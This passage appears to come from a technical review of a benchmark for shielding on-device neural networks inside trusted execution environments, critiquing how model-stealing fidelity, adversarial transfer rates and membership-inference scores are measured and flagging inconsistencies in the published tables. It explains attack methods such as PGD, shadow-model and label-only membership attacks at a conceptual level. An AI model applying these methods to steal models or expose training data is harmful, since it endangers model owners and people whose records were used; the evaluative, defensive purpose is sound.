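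DarkneTZ has the lowest fidelity of the five on CIFAR-100 and the highest on STL10 and UTKFace. This may be because its design makes the attacker use the victim's labels to relearn the final layer, which turns the network's features into a choice of class. The query budget provides about ten times as many labels per class for CIFAR-10 as for CIFAR-100. DarkneTZ's protection against this attacker may therefore depend more on the number of classes than on the choice of layer, and a larger query budget would erode it.

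The scores for TEESlice are close to those for full shielding, but on STL10 they are 12 points higher. TEESlice exposes only public weights, which the attacker has in either case, so the gap can't come from private information in the exposed part. A more likely cause is that the two attackers train substitutes with different architectures.

Some of the published numbers should be read with care. Without shielding, an attacker could use the victim model itself, which would give a fidelity of 100%, yet the reported no-shielding fidelity falls as low as 93.4%. Further training on the queried labels could explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues also list the same 20 values for Serdab under fidelity and transfer rate, so one of those columns is probably a copying error. The fidelity column is more likely to be correct, because the values rise and fall with Serdab's accuracy, as fidelity should,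 and the other schemes' transfer rates are mostly near 100%.

Some of the reported fidelities are also higher than is possible given the reported accuracies. According to the paper's separate list of victim accuracies, ResNet18 classifies 86.97% of UTKFace images correctly, and the no-shielding substitute classifies 90.78% correctly. The two must disagree on at least 3.8% of the images, but their reported fidelity implies that they disagree on only 3.0%. The same problem occurs in three more of the 12 combinations for which the list gives an accuracy. The tables probably come from different training runs, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

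### Scores that need no theft

A substitute can get part of its score without learning anything from the victim. *TEESlice* (2024), an expanded version of the benchmark paper, reports accuracies between 45.4% and 48.6% for substitutes built against full shielding on UTKFace, where the classifier sorts faces into four groups. Random guessing would score 25% if the groups were of equal size.

Unequal group sizes are the likely explanation. A substitute that assigns every face to the same group has an accuracy equal to that group's share of the test faces. If the largest group makes up a little under half of the dataset, an attacker who has learned nothing can still score about 46%. The five scores also lie within about three points of each other, although the networks differ greatly, as one would expect if most of the substitutes simply gave the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues report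 that the dataset has about 22,000 images, but not how many are in each group. An evaluator would have to count them to find the exact accuracy possible without learning anything.

Against SOTER, the AlexNet substitute has an accuracy of 58.9% on UTKFace, about ten points above the floor. The victim's accuracy is about 90%, so the attacker has covered roughly a quarter of the distance from the floor to the victim. The same score on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, would be a substantial theft. The UTKFace test set has only 2,200 images, so the random choice of images alone can move a score near 46% by about two points in either direction, at the 95% confidence level.

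Fidelity also has a floor, because two good classifiers agree whenever both are right. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram images and measured a looser form of fidelity, based on the five classes a network rates highest. A substitute trained on the victim's answers reached 84.2%. A substitute with the same architecture, trained on the correct labels instead and without querying the victim, reached 83.0%. Nearly all of the agreement came from the two networks being good at the same task.

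Interpreting a fidelity score requires comparing it with the score of an independently trained network of similar accuracy. The benchmark's full-shielding substitutes are too inaccurate to provide this comparison. On CIFAR-100, a fidelity of 95% is very unlikely to arise by chance when the victim is right on only 56% of images. The same score is less informative when the victim is ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, because two independent networks that were each right on 95% of images would agree on at least 90%.

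### Functional equivalence and exact weights

Jagielski and colleagues arrange the attacker's goals by difficulty. Accuracy is the easiest to achieve and fidelity is harder. Beyond both is functional equivalence, in which the substitute gives the same output as the victim for every possible input:

f̂(x) = f(x) for all x

*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) still uses the same three goals. Unlike functional equivalence, fidelity depends on which inputs are chosen. A fidelity score measured on ordinary photographs applies only to ordinary photographs, so an evaluator worried about unusual inputs has to measure agreement on those.

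Even functional equivalence does not mean that the attacker has the victim's weights. Doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron, along with its bias, and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, because ReLU(2a) = 2 · ReLU(a). So does reordering the neurons in a layer along with their weights. An attacker who sees only inputs and outputs can at best narrow the victim down to a family of networks that behave identically.

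Under partial shielding, the attacker reads many of the real weights directly. An accuracy score does not distinguish a substitute that contains most of the victim's true weights from one that imitates the victim with other weights. An attacker may want the true weights for reasons other than classification, because knowing the network's internals makes it possible to inspect what it has learned beyond its task. Jagielski and colleagues give this as a reason to seek functional equivalence.

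The benchmark's attacker ignores the numbers that pass between the TEE and the GPU, but these can reveal hidden weights exactly. *TEESlice* gives the example of a single shielded convolution whose inputs and outputs are undisguised. An attacker who collects enough of them can solve a system of linear equations for the weights. A scheme that leaks the layer completely could therefore still get a moderate score.

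### Inputs that a test set misses

A test set of 10,000 ordinary images gives little information about how two networks compare on rare inputs. Jagielski and colleagues examined this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They gave the attacker the victim's exact training set-up and varied only the random initial weights and the random order of the training data. They repeated each run ten times and measured agreement on ordinary test images, on images altered to fool the victim, and on random noise.

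| Inputs | Attacker copies both sources of chance | Attacker copies neither |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Images altered to fool the victim | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% |

On the test images, agreement never passed 93.7%, even with the same starting weights and the same order of data. Graphics processors don't repeat their arithmetic exactly, and the small differences seem to grow during training. On inputs other than ordinary images, agreement was at least 20 points lower. A trained substitute's reported fidelity can therefore hide wide disagreement on the inputs that matter to an attacker or a safety tester.

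Direct access to the weights largely removes this limit, because the weights already reflect the randomness of training. That may be why many of the benchmark's substitutes exceed 94% on datasets much harder than Fashion-MNIST.

Some behaviour is so rare that no practical number of queries would find it. Jagielski and colleagues prove that certain small networks return something other than zero on only a fraction p⁻ᵏ of their inputs, where p is the number of values each input can take and k depends on the width of the network. For images with 256 levels of brightness and k = 3, that is one input in about 17 million. A substitute that always returned zero would have nearly 100% fidelity on random inputs but would miss every nonzero output. They also show that checking two networks for functional equivalence is NP-hard even with all the weights of both, so no known method does it efficiently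 in every case. An evaluator can refute functional equivalence by finding one disagreement but can't usually confirm it by testing.

### What the theft saved

Accuracy and fidelity measure the finished substitute but not the effort that went into making it. In the attack on the Instagram-trained classifier, the victim correctly classified 84.2% of images in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and the best substitute that Jagielski and colleagues made correctly classified 64.5%. The same training method reached only 62.5% with the correct labels instead of the victim's answers. Using the victim's answers therefore gained the attacker two points and avoided the work of labelling about 130,000 images by hand.

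In a further experiment on CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues found that ordinary training on the victim's answers gave a substitute accuracy of 53% with 250 queries and 87% with 4,000. They then used MixMatch, which also guesses labels for images the attacker has not sent to the victim and learns from them. It reached 88% with 250 queries. An evaluator who reported only accuracy would rate this attack about equal to ordinary training with 4,000 queries, although it needed a sixteenth as many.

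These figures also cast doubt on the benchmark's lower reference point. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of under 500 queries, the benchmark's attackers reached only 11% to 24% accuracy against full shielding, and guessing would give 10%. Jagielski and colleagues reached 53% with half as many queries and no special method. The two set-ups are not equivalent, because their victim returned probabilities and their attacker had the victim's own training images without the labels. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a more skilful attacker could do much better against full shielding than the benchmark's did, which would reduce the advantage that the benchmark attributes to exposed weights.

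The saving can be expressed as the number of labelled examples an attacker would need to match a given substitute, starting from the public model alone. This number can be read from a graph of accuracy against the number of queries. Zhang and colleagues drew such graphs for full shielding and for TEESlice. For the older schemes, a graph of this kind would convert a score such as 87% into the number of labels that the exposed weights had saved. It would not include the computing time the attacker also saves by starting from weights that are already trained.

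### Scores for language models

The formulas for accuracy and fidelity suit a model that picks one class from a fixed list. Oliynyk and colleagues also found attacks on text models, including large language models, but judged the work outside image classification too scattered to support conclusions about how to evaluate it.

In their 2026 study of disguised language models on users' devices, Zhou and colleagues replace the graded score with a game that the attacker wins or loses. The attacker gets a fixed number of observations of the disguised weights and a fixed number of labelled examples, and may use any attack that runs in a feasible time. The attacker wins if

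Accuracy(substitute) ≥ Accuracy(victim) − δ

where δ is the shortfall that the evaluator tolerates, five percentage points in their tests. The victims were BERT-Base, an older text model, two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and one image model, ViT-Base.

This criterion handles weak victims better than plain accuracy does because it compares the substitute's performance with the victim's. Its definition also includes the attacker's budget. But it has no fidelity requirement. If the victim is right on 90% of inputs and the substitute on 85%, the attacker succeeds, even though the two may disagree on as many as a quarter of the inputs. If the substitute is six points behind the victim, the attacker fails, even though a competitor might still be willing to sell it.

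The outcome also depends on how hard the task is. If the public model, fine-tuned on the attacker's few labels, comes within five points of the victim, the attacker wins even against full shielding, and we can't learn anything about the exposed weights from the outcome. An evaluator therefore still needs the full-shielding score as well as the game's outcome. Zhou and colleagues measure this score and use it to judge their own stronger disguise, which on average lowers the substitute's accuracy to that level.

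Fidelity is harder to measure for models that write text than for these classifiers. Two good answers to the same question can differ in every sentence, and many models give a different answer each time, so counting identical outputs would give even a perfect copy a low score. Jagielski and colleagues' general definition of fidelity allows any measure of similarity between two outputs, although they used only agreement between labels. An evaluator could, for example, give both models the same opening text and count how often they predict the same next word. The score would depend on the measure, so two papers that both reported "fidelity" for text models might have measured quite different things.

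## Transferability of adversarial examples

Accuracy and fidelity measure how well a substitute handles ordinary inputs. But a thief may want the substitute for another purpose, such as using his own computer to find altered inputs that will fool the original.

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network answer wrongly. In a picture, the change can be too slight for a person to notice. For example, some face-recognition apps use a liveness detector, a model that checks whether the camera is pointed at a real person or a photograph. An attacker who could alter a photograph so that the detector accepts it might get into someone else's account.

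The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the substitute that also fool the victim. Papers often call it the attack success rate.

### Why examples transfer

To make an adversarial example, an attacker needs to know how the network's answer responds to a change in each pixel. Anyone who has the weights can calculate this. A common method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one small step:

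xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

L is the network's error on the image. Its gradient ∇L shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the error. The attacker changes every pixel's brightness by a small amount α in the direction that increases the error, and Proj then brings any pixel that has changed too much back within the attacker's limit.

An attacker without the victim's weights can calculate the gradient on a substitute network. If the two networks respond similarly to small changes to an image, a step that increases one network's error will usually increase the other's.

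Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used transferability to attack a model. They sent artificial inputs to the victim model, trained a substitute on the labels it returned, and made adversarial examples on the substitute. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow attacked commercial classification systems from Amazon and Google with 800 queries. Amazon's system misclassified 96.19% of the examples and Google's 88.94%. They found that examples often transfer even between networks with different architectures or training sets, if both networks do the same task.

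### Which examples count

Published definitions of the transfer rate differ in what they divide by. Oliynyk and colleagues print this formula, in which xᵢ′ is the altered version of image xᵢ, f is the victim and f̂ is the substitute:

Transferability = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1(f̂(xᵢ′) ≠ f̂(xᵢ) ⟹ f(xᵢ′) ≠ f(xᵢ′))

The arrow means "implies". The final comparison mistakenly compares the victim model's output on the altered image with itself, so the formula as written gives every attack a score of zero. The last term should be f(xᵢ), the victim model's output on the original image.

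The corrected formula still works only if every example fools the substitute, as Oliynyk and colleagues require. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever the "if" part is false, so an example that failed to fool the substitute would count as a success. Dividing the number of examples that fool both networks by the number that fool the substitute avoids this problem.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) also counts examples that fool both networks but divides by all the examples. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) counts every altered image that the victim gets wrong, whether or not it fooled the substitute. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images, of which 600 fool both networks, 200 fool only the substitute and 40 fool only the victim. The three definitions give 75% (600 of 800), 60% (600 of 1,000) and 64% (640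 of 1,000).

The last two definitions also compare the answers with the correct label, so they can count mistakes that the victim would have made anyway. The benchmark's AlexNet misclassifies about 44% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images, so an attack that changed nothing would score about 44% against it under Arakelyan and colleagues' definition.

### How the benchmark counts

Zhang and colleagues used PGD with seven steps and a maximum change of 0.03 per pixel value, or about 8/255 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. They define the transfer rate as the percentage of the substitute's adversarial examples that mislead the victim, but do not say whether this includes examples that fail on the substitute.

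The reported percentages suggest that the rates for ResNet18 on UTKFace were computed over 335 images. Excluding Serdab, the six different rates below 100% are 1.49%, 4.18%, 5.07%, 11.04%, 81.79% and 99.10%, which correspond to 5, 14, 17, 37, 274 and 332 images out of 335. A percentage picked at random would match a whole number of images out of 335 only about one time in 30.

Most values in the other rows fit totals that increase with the victim's accuracy, such as 227 for AlexNet on CIFAR-100 and 367 for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues probably altered about 385 images for each victim and counted only those that the victim had originally classified correctly. The total usually stays the same when the substitute changes, so they probably included examples that did not fool the substitute.

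These samples are small. With 335 images, the 95% confidence interval for a measured rate of 11% extends more than three percentage points in either direction.

### Transfer rates by scheme

The table summarises the 20 combinations of network and dataset for each scheme.

| Scheme | Average | Lowest | Highest | Results at exactly 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shielding | 99.9% | 98.8% | 100% | 18 |
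| DarkneTZ | 99.7% | 95.2% | 100% | 16 |
| ShadowNet | 98.2% | 64.1% | 100% | 18 |
| SOTER | 97.3% | 58.5% | 100% | 13 |
| Magnitude | 88.3% | 6.3% | 100% | 9 |
| Full shielding | 15.4% | 4.2% | 27.5% | 0 |
| TEESlice | 12.0% | 1.5% | 26.7% | 0 |

Serdab is missing because its 20 printed transfer rates duplicate its fidelity scores. The whole-number test suggests that the error is in the transfer column, since Serdab's figure of 91.78% for ResNet18 on UTKFace would be about 307.5 of 335 images. Zhang and colleagues' published conference version does not settle this because it reports only accuracy and membership inference and refers readers to a website for the other scores. The 20 values are not reliable as transfer rates.

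For the other four older schemes, 72 of the 80 results are above 95%. An attacker who reads the exposed part can therefore fool the victim almost as reliably as one who has all the weights. Magnitude's average is lower mainly because of ResNet34, where it scores 6.3% on CIFAR-10 and 8.9% on UTKFace. The CIFAR-10 result probably comes from a failed training run, and the substitute's accuracy on UTKFace was also very low.

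Zhang and colleagues also measured the transfer rate as they moved more of a network into the TEE. They left out ShadowNet, which has no setting for how much to shield. In 59 of the 80 cases, the rate fell to the full-shielding level only when the TEE did all the computation. One exception, Magnitude's failed run on CIFAR-10, makes it look as if shielding 5% of the computation were enough.

### Where transfer and accuracy disagree

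SOTER's result for AlexNet on UTKFace shows how far the two measures can diverge. The substitute's accuracy was 58.86%, only about ten points above the floor for that dataset, which suggests that SOTER protected the model fairly well. But the substitute's transfer rate was 92.71% (318 of 343 images), which suggests almost no protection.

The likely reason is that SOTER exposes about four fifths of the layers. Replacing the shielded layers with public ones may make the substitute's answers inaccurate, but an attacker can still use the layers the substitute shares with the victim to find which changes to a picture do the most damage. A substitute that is too inaccurate to sell can therefore still be good enough to prepare an attack.

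The transfer rate has the opposite weakness, since it stops distinguishing between schemes near the top of the scale. It averages almost 100% for both DarkneTZ and no shielding, although their fidelity scores differ by about ten points. Once a substitute is close enough to the victim for nearly every example to transfer, a closer substitute can barely raise the rate. A smaller permitted change to each input might separate the schemes again.

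The transfer rates under full shielding, the low end of the scale, also need careful interpretation. On CIFAR-100 they are between 24% and 27% for all five networks, although the substitutes classify only 11% to 17% of the images correctly. On UTKFace, the average is 8%. A victim's answer is probably easier to change when there are 100 classes, so part of the score may reflect the victim's fragility and not the quality of the theft. An evaluator could check this by adding random noise to the images, of the same size as the adversarial perturbations, and counting how often the victim's answer changes.

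### The effect of a shared architecture

Zhang and colleagues also measured transfer rates for the three guesses about TEESlice's architecture that they tested for accuracy. The table gives the averages over the four datasets.

| Original victim | Complete TEESlice model | Backbone alone | Original victim's architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 9.1% | 5.9% | 17.0% |
| ResNet18 | 13.3% | 14.3% | 12.8% |
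| ResNet34 | 11.5% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| VGG16 | 13.7% | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| VGG19 | 11.7% | 12.0% | 22.7% |

The victim's own architecture gave the highest rate in 14 of the 20 combinations and tied for the highest in one more. Zhang and colleagues report that it gave the highest rate every time in a further test with different query budgets. They consider this reasonable because adversarial examples transfer more easily between networks of the same architecture.

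The advantage is large for AlexNet and the two VGG networks and absent for the two ResNets. The backbone is also a ResNet, so all three guesses are closely related when the victim is a ResNet. The family of architectures may matter more than the exact match.

Against VGG16, the substitute with the original architecture was on average the least accurate of the three, but its adversarial examples had by far the highest transfer rate. An evaluator who relies on a single substitute chosen for its accuracy could therefore underestimate the danger from adversarial examples.

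### Examples made on the public model alone

The victim and the substitute usually derive from the same public model and may share weaknesses for that reason alone, so a high transfer rate does not by itself show that the exposed weights helped the attacker.

Arakelyan and colleagues measured how much an attacker can do with the public model. They fine-tuned 352 image classifiers from 21 families of pretrained networks, using four datasets and four methods of fine-tuning, and compared about 20,000 pairs of substitute and target. They also tried a "backbone attack", which uses only the public network B and needs no labels from the target. It applies PGD to increase

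L = 1 − cos(B(x′), B(x))

where B(x) is the list of numbers that the public network computes to describe image x, and cos measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. The attack alters the picture until the public network describes it quite differently, without aiming at any particular class. Arakelyan and colleagues report that it did better than strong attacks that rely on querying the target, and came close to attacks that use the target's own weights. It was also generally more effective than a substitute built with limited knowledge of how the target was fine-tuned.

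A test of partial shielding therefore needs a control that uses examples made on the public model alone, without exposed weights or queries, and tries them on the same victim. If the control scored 70% and the scheme 100%, the exposed weights would have added 30 points. Without the control, an evaluator might attribute the whole difference between 100% and the full-shielding score to the exposed weights.

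The benchmark does not include this control. Its full-shielding attacker and the attacker who knows only TEESlice's backbone both start from a public model, but then train on the victim's labels. Their low transfer rates are weak evidence that a public model gives little help, because these attackers calculated their gradients through a classifier trained on a few hundred labels at most, and the resulting model often classified barely better than chance. The backbone attack avoids that classifier.

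The benchmark's victims also seem to have stayed close to their public models. In the attack on ShadowNet, Zhang and colleagues restored more than 95% of the recovered filters, the small grids of weights in a convolution, to their original positions by finding the nearest filter in the public model. A better attack might therefore achieve much higher transfer rates under full shielding. Arakelyan and colleagues' results do not show how much higher, because they used networks pretrained without labels and a more generous way of counting.

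More recent work also suggests that a low transfer rate is weak evidence of safety. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that shared pretraining was strongly associated with transfer between models that recognise faked media. It warns that a poor match between substitute and target may produce a low rate even if the target is not robust. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports that averaging the versions of an example produced while refining it improves targeted transfer with negligible extra computation. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong answer, which is harder than producing any error.

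*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) sets an even harder goal. The attacker has only the public network, knows nothing about the task it was fine-tuned for, and succeeds only if the final model gives the answer the attacker chose. Targeted success rates might also suit tests of partial shielding, since untargeted rates are so often 100%.

An attacker who knows the average transfer rate still does not know which of his examples will work. Arakelyan and colleagues cite an earlier study that found this nearly impossible to predict for an unseen target. This matters less when the model is on the attacker's own device, because he can try each example there before using it against anyone else.

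The control matters most for TEESlice, because its shipped network contains the public model unchanged. Its average transfer rate of 12% is below that of full shielding, but Zhang and colleagues probably did not measure it on the shipped network. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, the TEESlice rate of 18.94% corresponds to 43 of 227 images, and the no-shielding rate also fits a total of 227. The shipped network is more accurate than the original AlexNet, so it should have given a larger total. The better results for substitutes with the original architecture also suggest that the shipped network was not tested. Examples made on the public model might fool it much more often than 12% of the time. That would not mean that TEESlice leaks private weights, since the attacker would use only public ones, and a fully shielded model fine-tuned from the same public network could have a similar weakness.

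## Membership inference

The weights that a scheme exposes can help an attacker copy the model and then carry out membership inference, which tests whether a particular record, such as a patient's scan, was in the victim's training data.

### Why training data stand out

Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on the same set of records. The error is usually measured by the loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The loss is about 0.01 when p = 0.99 and about 0.92 when p = 0.4. The loss of a large network can fall close to zero on every record it trains on, partly because it memorises individual records, but may be much higher on records it has never seen. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, trained image classifiers that got every training image right but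 only 90% of new images on CIFAR-10 and 60% on CIFAR-100.

The simplest attack classifies a record as a member of the training data if the model's loss on that record is below some threshold. Evaluators usually score such attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing is right half the time.

### Two attacks and two symptoms

Zhang and colleagues report four membership measures for each scheme. The confidence-based and gradient-based attacks classify each record as a member or non-member of the training set, while the generalization gap and the confidence gap are averages over groups of records.

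The confidence-based attack relies on a shadow model, a network that the attacker trains himself to learn how members and non-members differ:

1. The attacker splits his own data in two and trains the shadow model on one half.
2. He runs both halves through the shadow model and records the probabilities it returns. He knows which records were members because he chose them.
3. He trains a small classifier to tell members from non-members by these probabilities.
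4. He runs the record he is interested in through the target network and gives the resulting probabilities to the classifier.

The gradient-based attack also uses information that only someone with the network's weights can calculate. For each record, the attacker computes the loss and its gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the loss. Training has already fitted the network to the members, so their gradients tend to be small. A classifier learns this pattern, again with the help of a shadow model.

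The generalization gap is the network's accuracy on its training data minus its accuracy on test data. The confidence gap is the corresponding difference in average confidence. Both are symptoms of overfitting, which means fitting the training data much better than new data. Only someone who already knows which records are members can calculate these gaps, so they are useful to an evaluator but not an attacker.

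An attacker can still exploit the generalization gap without measuring it. He calls a record a member if the network classifies it correctly and a non-member if it does not. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call this the gap attack and use it as a baseline. It is right about a member whenever the network is right, and right about a non-member whenever the network is wrong. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is

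½ · A_train + ½ · (1 − A_test) = ½ + (A_train − A_test)/2

where A_train and A_test are the network's accuracies on training and test data. A network with a gap of 40 points therefore gives away membership with 70% accuracy to anyone who knows the correct labels.

A small gap between training and test accuracy does not prove that a model is private. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained classifiers on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, with and without copies shifted by a few pixels. Adding the shifted copies raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and narrowed the gap. But an attack that queried shifted versions of each image became more accurate, because the network had also learned to recognise them.

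### Reaching a label-only victim through the substitute

The victim model returns only labels, so the attacker runs both attacks on the substitute model, which should contain traces of the victim's training data. Under partial shielding, the substitute includes the victim's exposed weights, so it gets those traces directly.

Exposed weights can leak a lot of membership information, as results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 show. With no shielding, the confidence-based attack correctly judged the membership of 82.75% of the records. Its accuracy was 83.73% against ShadowNet, 82.92% against Serdab, 81.10% against DarkneTZ, 76.31% against SOTER and 67.55% against Magnitude. TEESlice and full shielding both reduced its accuracy to 50.00%. The gradient-based attack reached 89.07% with no shielding and 88.63% against Serdab.

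On AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16, the confidence-based attack scored on average between 1.16 times (SOTER) and 1.39 times (ShadowNet) as high as it did against full shielding. With no shielding, the ratio was also 1.39. The paper's introduction gives 1.28 as the top of the range, which does not match its results. The table averages all four measures over the 20 combinations of network and dataset, including those with ResNet34 and VGG19.

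| Scheme | Confidence-based attack | Gradient-based attack | Generalization gap | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shielding | 68.5% | 70.2% | 21.0 points | 22.8 points |
| ShadowNet | 68.4% | 71.4% | 20.9 | 22.5 |
| Serdab | 66.0% | 68.6% | 21.6 | 23.1 |
| DarkneTZ | 64.0% | 61.3% | 21.7 | 24.2 |
| Magnitude | 62.4% | 64.7% | 22.0 | 22.7 |
| SOTER | 57.9% | 56.9% | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| TEESlice | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
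| Full shielding | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |

The generalization gap is nearly the same under the older schemes as with no shielding. Under each of these schemes, the substitute was about 21 or 22 points more accurate on the victim's training data than on new data. The attack scores vary more and suggest that SOTER protects training data best.

SOTER's lead may be an artefact. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend comparing any attack that uses probabilities with the gap attack, because an attack with more information should not do much worse. On SOTER, the average gap between accuracy on members and non-members was 22 points, so the gap attack would have averaged 61%, three points more than the benchmark's confidence-based attack. It would have done better in 15 of the 20 combinations. For VGG16 on CIFAR-100, the substitute was 41 points more accurate on members than on non-members. Checking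 whether its answers were correct would have identified members with about 71% accuracy, but the confidence-based attack scored 50.10% and the gradient-based attack 50.00%.

The attacker's classifier probably caused this. Zhang and colleagues trained the shadow models with the same settings as the victims, apparently without applying any shielding scheme. SOTER's substitute combines the victim's layers with public ones, so its probabilities may differ from those of an ordinary network. For VGG16 on CIFAR-100, the substitute's confidence gap was only 5.8 points, compared with 36 points with no shielding. A classifier trained on ordinary networks could then label almost every record the same way.

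Choquette-Choo and colleagues found the same mistake in the evaluation of MemGuard, a defence that alters a model's output probabilities. Its designers had tuned their attacks on models without the defence, and the attacks scored no better than chance. An evaluator of partial shielding can avoid this mistake by applying the scheme to every shadow model and building a substitute from each shielded model before training the attack classifier.

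### Overfitted victims

Zhang and colleagues trained the victim models for these tests on only part of each dataset, for 100 passes through the data. All 20 reached at least 99.93% accuracy on their training data. Their test accuracy ranged from 47.91%, for AlexNet on CIFAR-100, to 92.95%, for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The AlexNet victim in the theft tests had more training data and scored about nine points higher than the AlexNet model here.

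Overfitting favours the attacker. With no shielding, the confidence-based attack averaged 77% on CIFAR-100, where the gap between the victims' training and test accuracy averaged 37 points, and 61% on UTKFace, where it averaged 13. These scores probably overstate what an attacker would learn from a commercial model, because a company would normally train on all of its data and take more care to limit overfitting. Carlini and colleagues similarly criticise earlier membership research for often using models with two to five times the error rate of their own.

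Not all of the gaps are extreme, however. The CIFAR-100 classifier that Carlini and colleagues describe as generalising well had 100% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy, similar to the 99.99% and 61.69% of the benchmark's ResNet18. A model that generalises better is also not always safer. At very low false-positive rates, Carlini and colleagues found their CIFAR-10 models easier to attack than their ImageNet models, although the CIFAR-10 models generalised better.

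Overfitted victims also make differences between schemes easier to see, since an attack on a network that has memorised nothing would score about 50% however badly the scheme protected it. Reporting each victim's gap next to its attack scores would let readers judge how far the results apply to their own models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) proposes a similar check that requires no attack. It found that the ratio of test loss to training loss was strongly related to the success of a leading membership attack.

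### The 50% floor

Zhang and colleagues treat an attack on a fully shielded model as equivalent to a random guess because, they argue, the public model from which the substitute starts contains no information about the private training data. The measured scores match random guessing almost perfectly: 17 of the 20 are 50.00%, and the other three lie between 49.91% and 50.08%.

These scores are closer to 50% than random guessing would produce. If the four parts of CIFAR-10 are equal, the test covers 30,000 records, and random guesses would typically miss 50% by about 0.3 points. The classifier probably gave every record the same verdict, which scores exactly 50%. The zero gaps for full shielding and TEESlice also seem to be based on argument. Zhang and colleagues reason that a substitute that never sees the victim's training data must score the same on training and test records.

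The argument holds for the substitute, but the attacker can still query the victim on the records he suspects were in its training data. A fully shielded model returns a label for each record, and the gap attack needs only that label and the correct one. It uses one query per record and no exposed weights. Its accuracy can be calculated from the training and test accuracies that Zhang and colleagues publish for their victims. The table compares it with their scores for full shielding and for the confidence-based attack with no shielding, averaged over the five networks.

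| Dataset | Full shielding, as reported | Gap attack on the fully shielded victim | No shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 56.7% | 66.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.0% | 68.6% | 77.2% |
| STL10 | 50.0% | 59.6% | 69.1% |
| UTKFace | 50.0% | 56.3% | 61.5% |
| All | 50.0% | 60.3% | 68.5% |

On this evidence, an attacker who can read none of the weights can get more than half of the apparent advantage of reading them all. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the gap attack would score 69.2% on the fully shielded model, which is higher than the 67.55% the benchmark's attacker scored against Magnitude when it had 99% of the weights. The same objection applies to TEESlice's 50%, but the size of the effect is unknown because Zhang and colleagues do not publish the training accuracy of the shipped TEESlice models.

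Better label-only attacks would raise the floor further. Choquette-Choo and colleagues measure how far an image is from the victim's decision boundary, where a small change makes the victim switch to another class. The attacker starts from a misclassified image, moves along the boundary towards the original, and records the shortest distance he finds. Members tend to lie further from the boundary because the network is more confident about them. On a CIFAR-100 classifier trained on 30,000 images, this attack was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.1% for an attack that used the probabilities and 83.5% for the gap attack.

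The boundary attack needs about 2,500 queries for each record, five times the benchmark's total query budget for a CIFAR dataset. Choquette-Choo and colleagues also describe versions that need fewer queries. One queries the victim model on a few shifted or rotated copies of the image, and another adds random noise and counts how often the answer stays the same. With fewer than 100 queries, their attacks still beat the gap attack by four percentage points. Since the model runs on the attacker's device, an evaluator should probably not rely on a query limit to keep the floor low.

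This leakage comes from the model's answers, so shielding cannot remove it and only changes to the training can. In tests by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, two methods consistently reduced it: strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, and differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one record. Both lowered accuracy considerably, though with private training the drop was much smaller when the model was fine-tuned from a public one.

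### True positives at low false-positive rates

Average accuracy has a more basic weakness than a misplaced floor, since it does not show whether the attacker can be sure about anyone. The true-positive rate is the share of members that an attack calls members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it calls members. Suppose a hospital trained a model on 10,000 patients, and two attacks are tested on those patients and 10,000 other people.

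| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Members called members | 9,000 | 500 |
| Non-members called members | 7,000 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 60.0% | 52.45% |
| True-positive rate | 90% | 5% |
| False-positive rate | 70% | 0.1% |
| Accusations that are correct | 56% | 98% |

Attack 1 has the better accuracy, but the people it flags as members are only slightly more likely than not to be members. Attack 2 flags few people, and nearly all of them are members. The difference grows when members are rare. If the 10,000 patients live in a city of a million, Attack 1 would wrongly flag 693,000 people, and only 1.3% of those it flagged would be members. Attack 2 would wrongly flag 990, and about a third of those it flagged would be members.

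Carlini and colleagues argue that evaluators should report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They point out that an attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about the rest has the same accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about every user, but only the first is a threat. They also prefer this pair of rates to a count of correct accusations because the rates don't depend on how common members are, which the evaluator often doesn't know.

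The loss-threshold attack shows the problem. It was 60% accurate against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy, but among the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members, it was right 48% of the time. It was good at recognising non-members, because an image with a very high loss almost certainly was not in the training data. That is of little use to someone trying to find patients in the training data.

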